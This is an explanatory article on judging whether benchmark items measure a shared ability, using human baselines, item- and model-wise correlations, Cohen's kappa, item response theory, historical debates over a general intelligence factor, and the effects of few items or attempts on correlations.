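# Using human baselines and cross-model correlations to judge whether benchmark items measure shared abilities

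## Items, success rates and the two ways to correlate them

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. Each separately scored question or task is an item, and the main result is usually the share of items that a model gets right. This share does not show which items the model got right. Two models that both score 50% may have solved the same half of the benchmark or opposite halves, and the items either model solved may not be the ones that people find easy.

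Readers take benchmark scores as measurements of an ability, such as reasoning or programming. But a total score supports a claim about an ability only if the items share one. Suppose half the items test arithmetic and the other half test knowledge of French wine. A model could then score 50% by answering all the arithmetic items correctly and none of the wine items, or the reverse. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that the 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* call for evidence that the items behave coherently as indicators of what they are meant to measure whenever someone interprets a single total. Benchmark makers cannot provide this evidence if they publish only totals, because it comes from the results on individual items.

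One way to gather that evidence is to give the same items to people and several models and compare which items each gets right. Researchers can put the results in a single table and correlate either its rows or its columns, which are very different analyses.

### A small response table

The table below uses invented numbers, with one row per test-taker and one column per item. Each cell holds a success rate, the share of attempts that were correct. Each model tried every item ten times, and ten people tried every item once.

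| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Model C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| Model D | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.40 |

The first row is a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same items under stated conditions. The conditions are part of the definition because they can affect performance. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested people on 960 questions about images. Accuracy was 67% when participants saw the image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 81% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked.

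Ability is whatever makes a test-taker succeed more often, and difficulty is whatever makes test-takers fail an item. The crudest estimates are the row average for ability and the column average for difficulty. Item response theory, a family of statistical models, estimates ability and difficulty together. Both quantities depend on which test-takers and items are in the table, as Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. For example, item 6 is the hardest item for people, only one in ten of whom solve it, but the second easiest for Model B.

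### Correlation across items: comparing two rows

People, Model A and Model B all average 50%. To find out whether two of them succeed on the same items, we can compute the correlation across items between their rows, which measures whether their success rates rise and fall together.

The usual measure is the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. To calculate it for the people and Model A, we first subtract each row's average from its entries. The people's row becomes 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, −0.1, −0.2, −0.4, and Model A's becomes 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, −0.2, −0.3, −0.4. We then multiply the two rows item by item and add up the products, which gives 0.48. Finally, we divide by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares, 0.42 and 0.58. The result is 0.48 / 0.494, or 0.97, so Model A does well on the items that people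 do well on. The same calculation for the people and Model B gives −0.10, so Model B's successes are almost unrelated to people's, even though its total is the same as Model A's.

The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation computed on ranks. Ranking the six items by success rate gives the same order for Model A and the people, so their Spearman correlation is 1, although the success rates do not lie on a straight line. For Model B and the people it is −0.14. Researchers often report both correlations. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) reported both for the scores that seven language models assigned to the same texts, to separate linear agreement from agreement about order. On benchmark items, Spearman is the safer choice when a test-taker's success rates bunch near 0 or 1, because it uses only the order.

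A correlation across items shows whether the same items tend to be difficult for two test-takers. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), the Spearman correlation of right and wrong answers between pairs of the four models ranged from 0.40 to 0.52. The study cited this to justify using the other models' success on an item as a rough gauge of its difficulty.

### Overlap and kappa: counting solved items

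Many benchmarks record one attempt per item, so every cell is either right or wrong. We can convert the invented table to that form by counting an item as solved if its success rate exceeds one half. Model A then solves items 1, 2 and 3, and Model B solves items 1, 4 and 6.

The overlap of solved items, also known as the Jaccard index, is the number of items that both models solve divided by the number that at least one of them solves. Models A and B share one item out of five, so their overlap is 0.2. Overlap has a problem as a measure because it rises with the scores. Two models that each solve 95% of a benchmark, with failures scattered independently, have an overlap of about 0.9. Simple agreement, the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong, has the same problem. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) gives an agreement of 0.905 for two independent test-takers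 with these scores.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 to compare human raters, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent test-takers with the same accuracies would agree by chance. If the accuracies are *p* and *q*, it equals *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), the chance that both are right plus the chance that both are wrong. Models A and B each solve half the items, so their expected agreement is 0.50. They agree on only two of the six, item 1 (both right) and item 5 (both wrong). Kappa is therefore (0.33 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or −0.33, which is negative because they agree less often than expected by chance. Models A and C agree on every item except item 4, and their kappa is 0.67.

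Measures of agreement can differ widely on the same results. On *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of 223 professional tasks, one model passed 61 tasks and another passed 47, with 26 in common. The overlap is 32% of the 82 tasks that at least one model passed. The models agree on 75% of all tasks because both failed most of the benchmark. Independent models with the same pass rates would agree on 63%, and kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is 0.32.

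*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced kappa, under the name error consistency, as a way to compare image-recognition networks with people on the same pictures. In one experiment, each picture had the shape of one object and the surface texture of another. Kappa averaged 0.331 between two people and was 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network of the time. Two networks of quite different design had a kappa of 0.711. The paper concludes that people and networks were very likely using different strategies. It also notes that similar errors are necessary for a shared strategy but do not prove one.

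Kappa is closely related to the Pearson correlation. Athreya and Malladi show that its numerator is twice the covariance between the two rows. Covariance is the average product of the same deviations used to compute Pearson. For two test-takers with right-or-wrong records, the two measures are equal when accuracies are equal and differ when they are not. Subtracting 0.3 from every success rate in a row leaves its Pearson correlations unchanged, but agreement on right and wrong answers may fall sharply.

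Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, prove that when two test-takers are equally accurate, a kappa of 0.3 is what would result if one copied 30% of its answers from the other and produced the rest independently. This interpretation fails when the accuracies differ, because the difference limits how high kappa can be. Suppose people solve half the items and a model solves 95%. Even if people also miss every item the model misses, the two agree on only 55% of items against an expected 50%, so kappa cannot exceed 0.10. If the model solves everything, kappa is 0 regardless of which items people solve. A low kappa between people and a very strong model may therefore reflect little more than the model's high accuracy.

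Kappa also depends on how the human answers to each item are combined. Kang and colleagues take the majority answer among participants. Under a similar majority rule, the people in the invented table solve items 1, 2 and 3, exactly as Model A does, so kappa is 1. Athreya and Malladi instead keep the share of people who were right on each item. With that formula, kappa between Model A and the same people falls to 0.47, because individuals often depart from the majority. Both values are valid, but a kappa against a majority should not be compared with a kappa against individuals.

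### Correlation across models: comparing two columns

A correlation across models compares two columns, leaving out the people, and shows whether two items rank the test-takers alike. On both items 2 and 5, for example, Model C does best, followed by Models A, D and B. The calculation is the same as before, except that each column's average is subtracted instead of each row's. The deviations are 0.2, −0.4, 0.4, −0.2 for item 2 and 0.05, −0.15, 0.15, −0.05 for item 5. The products sum to 0.14 and the sums of squares are 0.40 and 0.05, so the Pearson correlation is 0.99.

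Items 2 and 5 differ greatly in difficulty, with the models averaging 0.60 on Item 2 and 0.15 on Item 5. Items 2 and 4 have the same average, 0.60, but their correlation across models is −0.67, since Model B fails at one and excels at the other. Whether two items are equally difficult therefore does not determine whether they measure the same thing. The table is invented, and figures like these from only four real models would mean very little.

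The two correlations can differ because they subtract different averages. A correlation across items subtracts each row's average, so the test-takers' overall strength doesn't affect it, and the result depends mostly on differences in difficulty between items. A correlation across models subtracts each column's average, which removes item difficulty and leaves the differences between test-takers. If four models had identical rows, with success rates that varied between items, every correlation across items would be 1, but correlations across models would be undefined because each column would contain the same number four times. If instead each model had the same success rate on all six items, but some models were better than others, every pair of columns would correlate perfectly, and correlations across items would be undefined because the rows would be flat.

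Psychologists have also drawn this distinction. Factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying causes behind many correlations, began with correlations between tests over a group of people. In *Technique of Factor Analysis*, a letter to *Nature*, Stephenson (1935) pointed out that the technique "can also be inverted", so that one correlates the people over a set of tests or other material. The two are easy to confuse because they come from the same table, and authors call both "correlation between models" or "agreement" without always naming the direction.

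*Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026) uses both approaches. Its response table covers 29 language models and 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions in eight subject areas. One analysis uses the relations between models across the questions. It describes each question by which models got it right, then checks whether questions from the same subject lie close together. Another analysis takes two subjects at a time and computes the Spearman correlation, across the 29 models, between accuracy in one subject and accuracy in the other. The researchers had to drop another 85 questions that every model failed, because those questions can't help rank the models.

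The same method extends from items to whole benchmarks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) correlated model rankings across 56 benchmarks and found, for instance, a correlation of 0.57 between CALM, a test of social bias, and EntityMatching, a test of reasoning.

### What a total score needs

Of the two kinds of correlation, the one across models bears directly on whether it makes sense to report a total score. A shared ability is a property of test-takers that affects success on many items, which explains why those items rank test-takers alike. The 0.97 correlation between the people and Model A shows that the two have trouble with the same items. It doesn't use the results of Models B, C and D, so it can't show whether the items rank the models alike.

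A standard check is to correlate models' scores on each item with their total scores on all the other items. In the invented table, this correlation is 0.62 for item 5 and −0.22 for item 6, so models that do well on the rest of the test tend, if anything, to do worse on item 6. Jiang and colleagues ran this check on 567 items from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, using 66 models. One item had a correlation of 0.84. Others had correlations that were close to zero or negative, which can be a sign of an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key.

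Passing such a check doesn't show what the items share. Jiang and colleagues also examined 1,000 items from a benchmark task meant to test basic deduction. A typical item states that sheep are afraid of mice, that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, and asks what Emily is afraid of. The items fell into three clusters based on which models solved them, and the clusters corresponded to the correct answer. For example, items whose answer was "wolf" mostly went together. The models apparently differed partly in how readily they named particular animals. Two "wolf" items can rank models alike because some models are more inclined to answer "wolf", and a correlation across models wouldn't distinguish this from a difference in deductive ability.

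## What theory predicts if items measure one shared ability

If every item in a benchmark draws on a single ability, we can use item response theory to calculate what the response table should look like. Under this assumption, two models can rely on the same ability and still show no correlation across items.

### The Rasch model

The simplest member of the family is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. It gives each test-taker a number for ability and each item a number for difficulty. The chance of success depends only on the gap between the two:

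P(success) = σ(ability − difficulty)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the probability of success is 0.50. It rises to 0.73 when ability is one unit higher and 0.88 when it is two units higher, and falls to 0.27 when ability is one unit lower and 0.12 when it is two units lower. A model with an ability of 1 therefore has a 0.73 probability of success on an item of difficulty 0 and a 0.27 probability on an item of difficulty 2. The scale has no natural zero, because adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves the gaps between them, and so the probabilities, unchanged.

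Kruis and Maris (2016), in *Three representations of the Ising model*, point out that under the Rasch model, a test-taker with more ability is more likely to get any given item right, and every test-taker is more likely to get an easy item right than a hard one. If people and AI models both followed the Rasch model with the same item difficulties, the items would have the same order of difficulty for all of them. In the invented table of people and four models, item 6 was the hardest for people and the second easiest for Model B, which could happen only by chance under the Rasch model. Psychologists call it differential item functioning when an item is easier for one group than for another of equal overall ability.

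### Adding discrimination

Some items separate strong test-takers from weak ones more sharply than others. The two-parameter model allows for this by giving each item a second number, its discrimination:

P(success) = σ(discrimination × (ability − difficulty))

The table below gives the chance of success on two items that both have a difficulty of 0.

| | Ability −1 | Ability 0 | Ability 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
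| Item X (discrimination 2) | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Item Y (discrimination 0.5) | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Item X is the harder of the two for the weak test-taker and the easier for the strong one, so the order of item difficulty can differ between test-takers even if only one ability is involved. The order can even reverse completely. If all items have a difficulty of 0 but differ in discrimination, the success rates of a model of ability 1 and a model of ability −1 add up to 1 on each item, so the correlation between the two models' success rates across items is exactly −1.

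The model with more ability still has the higher predicted success rate on every item, as long as discrimination is positive. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note this in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, which applies both equations to language models. In the example just given, the stronger model beats the weaker one on every item, even though the correlation between them is −1.

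### Local independence

Both equations describe one item at a time, but to predict correlations we also need to know how answers to different items are related. The usual assumption, local independence, is that once we know a model's ability, its answer to one item tells us nothing more about its answer to another. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, list this as one of the framework's two basic assumptions, along with the curve that links ability to success. If a model has a 0.73 chance of solving one item and a 0.50 chance of solving another, it should solve both about 0.73 × 0.50 = 37% of the time.

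Answers can still correlate strongly over a group of models. Suppose half the models have an ability of 2 and half have an ability of −2, and each tries two items of difficulty 0 once. The strong models get both right with probability 0.88², and the weak ones with probability 0.12². On average, 39.5% of the models get both right, compared with 25% if the answers were unrelated, and the correlation between the two items is 0.58. Within either half, the correlation is zero. The claim that a shared ability explains a correlation therefore means that the correlation should disappear among test-takers of equal ability.

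Answers to different items can stay correlated even after accounting for the shared ability. *Bayesian analysis of dynamic item response models in educational testing* (2013) gives the example of a student's health or mood on the day, which affects all the answers from one sitting. Answers to questions about the same passage can also stay correlated, because a test-taker who misreads the passage may get all of them wrong.

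Language models can also break the assumption in less familiar ways. Jiang and colleagues found that results were correlated across deduction items whose correct answer was "wolf", which a shared deductive ability alone would not explain. Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, using results from 1,348 language models. They extended the Rasch model by placing language models and items on a map, so that a language model does better on items near it than ability and difficulty alone would predict. The 250 items of one task, Navigation, formed two separate groups on the map, one with the 145 items whose correct answer is "No" and the other with the 105 whose correct answer is "Yes". Luo and colleagues caution that the two kinds of item may also differ in content, so a preference for one answer is only one possible explanation.

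### Why a low correlation across items can mislead

Two limiting cases show how little a correlation across items may have to do with shared ability.

If all the items measure a single ability and are equally hard, each model's measured success rates differ from item to item only by chance. One model's chance variation is unrelated to another's, so the correlation between models across items will be zero on average. Someone who saw only this correlation might wrongly conclude that the models were using different abilities.

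In the other case, the models are equally able and the items vary in difficulty. Any two models then correlate perfectly across items, but the items do not correlate across models, so we can't tell whether the items share an ability. Half of them could test arithmetic and half French wine, and the models' rows of scores would still be identical as long as the models were equally good at arithmetic and equally good at wine.

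Real benchmarks fall between these extremes, and the range of item difficulty strongly affects the correlation. Suppose two models both have an ability of 0 and try each item once. If half the items have a difficulty of −0.5 and the other half 0.5, the correlation between the models' right and wrong answers is only 0.06. If the difficulties are −2 and 2, with the same models and the same ability, it is 0.58. Both correlations fall short of 1 because single attempts are noisy. A low correlation across items is therefore not, by itself, evidence of different abilities. A benchmark whose makers have removed the very easy and very hard items will tend to produce a low correlation even if the remaining items measure one shared ability.

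### What different abilities would look like

Now suppose that items 1 to 3 require arithmetic and items 4 to 6 require knowledge of wine. Model E has an arithmetic ability of 1 and a wine ability of −1, and Model F has the reverse. Each set of three contains an easy, a medium and a hard item. The Rasch formula, using whichever ability the item requires, gives these success rates:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Average |
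|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | |
| Model E | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Model F | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The two averages are equal, and the correlation across all six items is −0.27. Within each set of three it is 0.97, because both models do better on the easier items in both arithmetic and wine. The overall correlation combines this shared pattern of difficulty within each subject with the models' opposite strengths between subjects. If we shrink the strengths and weaknesses from 1 to 0.5, the shared pattern outweighs the opposite strengths and the correlation rises to 0.48, even though there are still two abilities and the models still have opposite profiles. So a positive correlation across items doesn't rule out different abilities. We also saw in the example with varying discrimination that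 a negative correlation doesn't prove them.

Comparing which model is ahead on which items gives better evidence. Model E beats Model F on every arithmetic item and loses on every wine item. Neither the Rasch model nor the two-parameter model allows such a reversal, since in both the more able AI model has a higher chance of success on each item. A single reversed item might come from chance or a wrong answer key. A reversal between two groups of items is evidence of different abilities if it is too large to be due to chance and recurs on new items of the same two kinds.

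Adding Model G, which is strong in both subjects, and Model H, which is weak in both, makes the reversal visible in correlations across models. Over these four models, any two arithmetic items correlate perfectly, as do any two wine items, but an arithmetic item and a wine item have a correlation of exactly 0. The pattern to look for is high correlations within groups of items and lower ones between groups. This pattern is weaker if the models that are good at one subject are mostly good at the other.

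Luo and colleagues give a real example of a reversal. Two language models with 70 billion parameters, OpenBuddy and Smaug, scored 64.97% and 64.85% on BIG-Bench Hard, a difference of seven correct answers out of 5,761. OpenBuddy did better on 250 questions about adjective order, and Smaug did better on 250 logical deduction questions. These are arguably different abilities.

A second pair of models in the same study calls for more caution. On 250 items about humorous edits to names, two versions of Mistral 7B scored 109 and 113. One was about 30 percentage points ahead on items whose correct answer was option A, and the other was about 35 points ahead where it was option C. This reversal shows that something besides a single ability affects success, but it may be only a tendency to choose one letter. Both pairs were also selected from the more than 900,000 possible pairs among 1,348 models,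 so we can't infer from them how common such reversals are.

Even when two abilities are present, the response table does not determine what they are. The two-parameter model extends to several abilities by adding them inside σ, with a separate weight for each ability on each item. Chen and colleagues note that one can then rotate the abilities, replacing them with mixtures of one another, without changing any of the predicted responses. Arithmetic and wine in the example could equally be "average strength" and "lead of arithmetic over wine". Models E and F would then have equal average strength and opposite leads, with exactly the same success rates. To choose between the descriptions, researchers need something beyond the response table, such as a decision made in advance about which items measure which ability.

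### Spearman's general factor

Even if different abilities show up as low correlations between groups of items, positive correlations among all the items may not prove that they share a single cause. People's scores on mental tests nearly always correlate positively, and psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether a single cause explains this.

The case for a single cause goes back to Spearman's *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904). At a preparatory school, he compared pupils' standing in four school subjects, in music and in telling apart tones of slightly different pitch. All the correlations were positive, from 0.83 between classics and French to 0.40 between music and pitch discrimination. Spearman also based his argument on a hierarchy among the subjects. Classics correlated more strongly than French with the remaining subjects, French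 mostly correlated more strongly with them than English did, and so on down to music.

A single general factor predicts this. If two tests correlate only because both depend on the factor, their correlation is the product of two numbers, one for how strongly each test depends on it. Suppose classics depends on the factor with a strength of 0.9 and French with a strength of 0.8. Then classics will correlate 0.9/0.8, or about 1.13, times as strongly as French with every other test. Spearman's correlations come fairly close to a constant ratio:

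| | English | Mathematics | Pitch discrimination | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Ratio | 1.16 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.11 |

Spearman concluded that dissimilar intellectual activities correlate because all are "variously saturated with some common fundamental Function". After correcting for measurement error, he put the share of the common factor at 99% for classics, 74% for mathematics and 49% for music. He acknowledged exceptions among closely similar activities, such as Latin translation and Latin grammar, which had something further in common that French did not share. He left open what the common function was, allowed that it might be a group of functions, and said the law needed far more evidence. His chief correlation with pitch discrimination at this school came from only 22 children.

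### Thomson's overlapping samples

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, used dice to argue against inferring a single cause from the hierarchy. He threw 145 dice for each imaginary boy, whose score on each of ten tests was the sum of certain dice. Of the 145 dice, 109 counted in only one test each. The other 36 each counted in two to five tests, so no die counted in all ten.

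The expected correlation between two tests equals the number of dice they share divided by the square root of the product of their total numbers of dice. One test used 20 dice and another used 21, with five in common, so their expected correlation was 5 / √(20 × 21), or 0.24. The full table of expected correlations formed a hierarchy that differed by only 0.016 on average from one with a true general factor. Thomson calculated that it would take more than 1,000 test-takers to begin to tell the two apart.

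Thomson and his students then threw the dice for 36 imaginary boys, 5,220 dice in all, and applied Spearman's criterion, which should be near 1 if there is a general factor. The result was 1.04. Thomson concluded that the calculations could not distinguish a general factor from overlapping smaller ones, and that the existence of general ability remained an open question.

Thomson admitted that he had arranged the overlaps to get this result, but his later theory did not need this arrangement. *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) sets out the mathematics. The theory assumes that the mind contains many small elements, called "bonds", and that each test draws on a random share of them. A test that draws on 64% of the bonds and one that draws on 25% will have about 16% of all the bonds in common, which gives a correlation of 0.16 / √(0.64 × 0.25), or 0.4. In general, the expected correlation is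 the square root of the product of the two shares. This is again a product of one number for each test, so Spearman's constant ratios follow.

Tredoux, who defends Spearman, replies that a reservoir of bonds, any of which can help with any test, is just general ability divided into parts. This reply is somewhat persuasive against the later theory, but much less so against the original dice model, in which no die counted in more than half the tests. The two explanations also differ in practice, because a researcher could in principle find and alter a single cause but not thousands of interchangeable small skills.

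*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) also summarises three objections to the bonds theory based on evidence about people. First, some very narrow tests depend heavily on the general factor, although the theory implies they draw on few bonds. Second, scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly, while some apparently unrelated tests correlate highly. Third, brain damage sometimes causes very specific impairments, where the theory predicts general ones. *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) nevertheless took up the theory again.

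### Skills that help one another grow

Van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third explanation, which they called mutualism. It needs neither a common cause nor tests that sample the same elements. Each mental skill starts small and grows towards a limit set by its own resources, and every skill helps the others grow. Better short-term memory, for instance, helps a child develop better strategies, and better strategies make memory more efficient. The equation comes from ecology, where it describes species that benefit one another:

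dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of skill i, aᵢ its speed of growth, Kᵢ its resources and Mᵢⱼ how strongly skill j helps it. The sum runs over all the other skills. Growth stops when a skill's level equals its own resources plus the help it receives, or xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 skills each. The resources for different skills were unrelated, so having good resources for memory did not make a person more likely to have good resources for language. With no mutual help, the final skills did not correlate. When every M was 0.05, the correlations were close to 0.5 and a single factor fitted the data well. The equation for the final levels gives a similar correlation. Raising one skill's resources by 1 raises that skill by 1.14 and each of the other 15 by 0.19, so if all resources vary equally, any two skills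 correlate at 0.51. The result also held when many of the M were zero and when about 5% were negative, meaning that some skills hindered others.

The researchers also ran a version with no mutual help in which the resources correlated at 0.5, as a common cause would make them. The correlations between skills and the fit of a single factor were much the same as with mutual help. But with a common cause, two people with the same high general ability have it for the same reason. Under mutualism, one person may have it because of good resources for memory, another because of good resources for language, and a third because they have no weak spot.

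### One set of data, several causes

Better data of the same kind might not settle whether items measure one shared ability, because even a perfect fit to the Rasch model would be equally good evidence for a network with no hidden ability. Kruis and Maris prove that the Rasch model, with a suitable distribution of ability, is mathematically identical to a network in which all the items influence one another equally. The network comes from the physics of magnets, and its formula contains the exponential of the squared sum of all the answers. A known identity rewrites this exponential as an average over a new variable, with the sum no longer squared. The formula then splits into one factor per item, and the new variable has the same role as ability in the Rasch model. *Reconciling Latent Variables and Networks* (Kistermann, Marsman and colleagues, 2026) reviews several such equivalences.

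Kruis and Maris show that the same data can also arise from selection. Suppose success on three items is unrelated, but a researcher includes only models that solved all three or none. In that sample the items correlate perfectly. Less extreme selection also creates correlations, though weaker ones, so a study that compares the best current models with a few very weak ones and leaves out the middle may find a shared ability that is partly a product of its sample.

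Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, extends the old dispute to language models, distinguishing a general factor that statistically summarizes correlations from one that causes them. Positive correlations between benchmarks could reflect a mechanism that the models share, but they could also come from overlapping training data or from later models being better at nearly everything. To illustrate the last possibility, suppose four models were released one after another, and their developers improved arithmetic and wine knowledge at the same pace, so that the models' abilities in both subjects were −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Every arithmetic item and every wine item would then rank the four models in the same order, even if knowing about wine did not help with arithmetic.

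## How few items and few attempts distort a correlation

The Rasch examples used exact success rates, but a researcher who compares real models has only estimates from a limited set of items, often with a single attempt at each. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two errors that result. Data noise comes from having these particular items rather than similar ones, and prediction noise comes from a model giving different answers on repeated attempts at the same item. With few items, a correlation may come out far too high or far too low. Having few attempts per item biases it towards zero, and adding items doesn't remove that bias.

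### Too few items

The statistician Ronald Fisher found a simple way to put an interval around a correlation *r*. We first convert it to another scale:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

Over repeated samples of *n* items, z varies around its true value with a standard deviation of about 1/√(n − 3), whatever the true correlation is. For a 95% interval, we go 1.96 standard deviations to either side of z and convert both ends back to correlations. Intervals built this way should contain the true correlation in 95% of studies.

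Research on analogy problems found a correlation of 0.526 between people and a model over 18 items. The corresponding z is 0.585 and its standard deviation is 1/√15, or 0.258, so the interval runs from 0.079 to 1.091 on the z scale. Converted back to correlations, it runs from 0.08 to 0.80, so the true correlation could be very strong or almost zero. The table shows how the interval shrinks with more items, and how large a correlation can easily get when there is no true relation.

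| Items | 95% interval around 0.526 | Range of 95% of results if there is no relation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.50 to 0.94 | −0.81 to 0.81 |
| 18 | 0.08 to 0.80 | −0.47 to 0.47 |
| 50 | 0.29 to 0.70 | −0.28 to 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.37 to 0.65 | −0.20 to 0.20 |
| 400 | 0.45 to 0.59 | −0.10 to 0.10 |

For a correlation across models, *n* is the number of models, so adding thousands of items to a benchmark would not narrow the interval for the correlation between two given items. Items 2 and 4 in the invented table had a correlation of −0.67 over four models, and Fisher's interval for it runs from −0.99 to 0.82.

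Fisher's formula assumes that scores roughly follow a bell curve, which right-or-wrong answers do not. For a true value of 0.5 and 400 items, it gives an interval about 0.15 wide. Klein and colleagues simulated the same case for kappa by letting one test-taker copy a fixed share of another's answers. Their intervals were about 0.2 wide, and wider when both test-takers got nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong. A width of 0.2 is roughly the size of the gap between human-human and human-model kappa in the vision experiments they examined. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per test-taker.

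Klein and colleagues also reanalysed a well-known comparison in which 52 vision models, and usually four to six people per experiment, classified photographs distorted in 17 ways. They used the bootstrap, which redraws the items at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result thousands of times to see how much it varies. People still agreed with one another more than any model agreed with people. The ranking of the models was less certain, because every model's interval overlapped its neighbours'. On Brain-Score, a public ranking of vision models by their resemblance to the brain and to human behaviour, any of the top ten could have been the second most human-like on this measure. The Brain-Score result is less secure because they had no item-level answers for it and had to simulate them.

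Bootstrap intervals are also unreliable with small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested them on one model's success rate. They drew 100 true rates at random, simulated 200 benchmarks for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. The usual 95% interval, the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. At 100 questions, it contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow. Correlations are harder to estimate than averages, so a bootstrap interval for a correlation across 18 items should be trusted even less.

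### Too few attempts

Suppose we write a model's measured success rate on each item as its true rate plus a chance error. The errors average zero, and one model's errors are unrelated to the other's, so on average they don't change the covariance between the two rows. They do increase the variance of each row. Reliability is the share of the variance in measured scores that is not chance and would recur on repetition, so a row's measured variance equals its true variance divided by its reliability. A correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances, and therefore:

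observed r = true r × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Having few attempts per item weakens the observed correlation between models, an effect called attenuation. For example, if two models have identical true success rates, 25% on half of the items and 75% on the other half, their true correlation is 1. The true rates lie 0.25 above or below their average of 0.50, so the true variance is 0.25², or 0.0625. A single attempt per item adds chance variance of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875, which brings the total variance to 0.25. Reliability, the true variance divided by the total, is therefore 0.0625 / 0.25 = 0.25, and the observed correlation is also 0.25.

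The overlap of solved items is just as misleading. Both models succeed on 6.25% of the hard items and 56.25% of the easy ones, for an average of 31.25%. At least one model succeeds on 68.75% of items. The overlap is therefore 0.3125 / 0.6875, or about 0.45, and the two models together solve 19 percentage points more than either alone. Someone might conclude that the models have complementary strengths, even though they do not differ.

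More attempts help because they average out the chance errors. If one attempt has reliability ρ, the average of *n* attempts has reliability:

nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With eight attempts per item, this is 2 / 2.75, so the two identical models correlate at about 0.73. Reaching 0.8 takes 12 attempts. Adding items does not raise the correlation. One attempt at each of 10,000 items would give a very precise estimate of 0.25.

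A real model can disagree with itself this much. In October 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI ran OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro twice on 48 research-level mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the model solved six problems in each run and eight in all, so it solved only four both times. The overlap was 0.50 and kappa was 0.62. If the runs had come from two different models, the overlap might have looked like evidence of different mathematical abilities. The first run used OpenAI's web app and the second used Epoch's own software, which may account for part of the disagreement. A single problem also changes the overlap noticeably. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch credited GPT-5 Pro with another problem in January 2026 to correct a grading fault. If that problem counts for one run only, the overlap falls to 0.44, and if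 it counts for both, it rises to 0.56.

Combining more runs raises the number of problems solved at least once. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* counted 165 of 290 problems as solved by at least one of 127 runs, but 32 of those runs were repeats of GPT-5, so the total reflects both differences between models and luck.

### How reliable single attempts are

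*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured reliability directly by having models attempt most questions 64 times. The questions came from GAIA, which requires tools such as web search, and from a set of 50 FRAMES questions, which require facts from several documents. On GAIA, the reliability of one attempt ranged from 0.30, for GPT-4o on the hardest level, to 0.77, for GPT-5 on the easiest. On FRAMES it ranged from 0.50 to 0.74.

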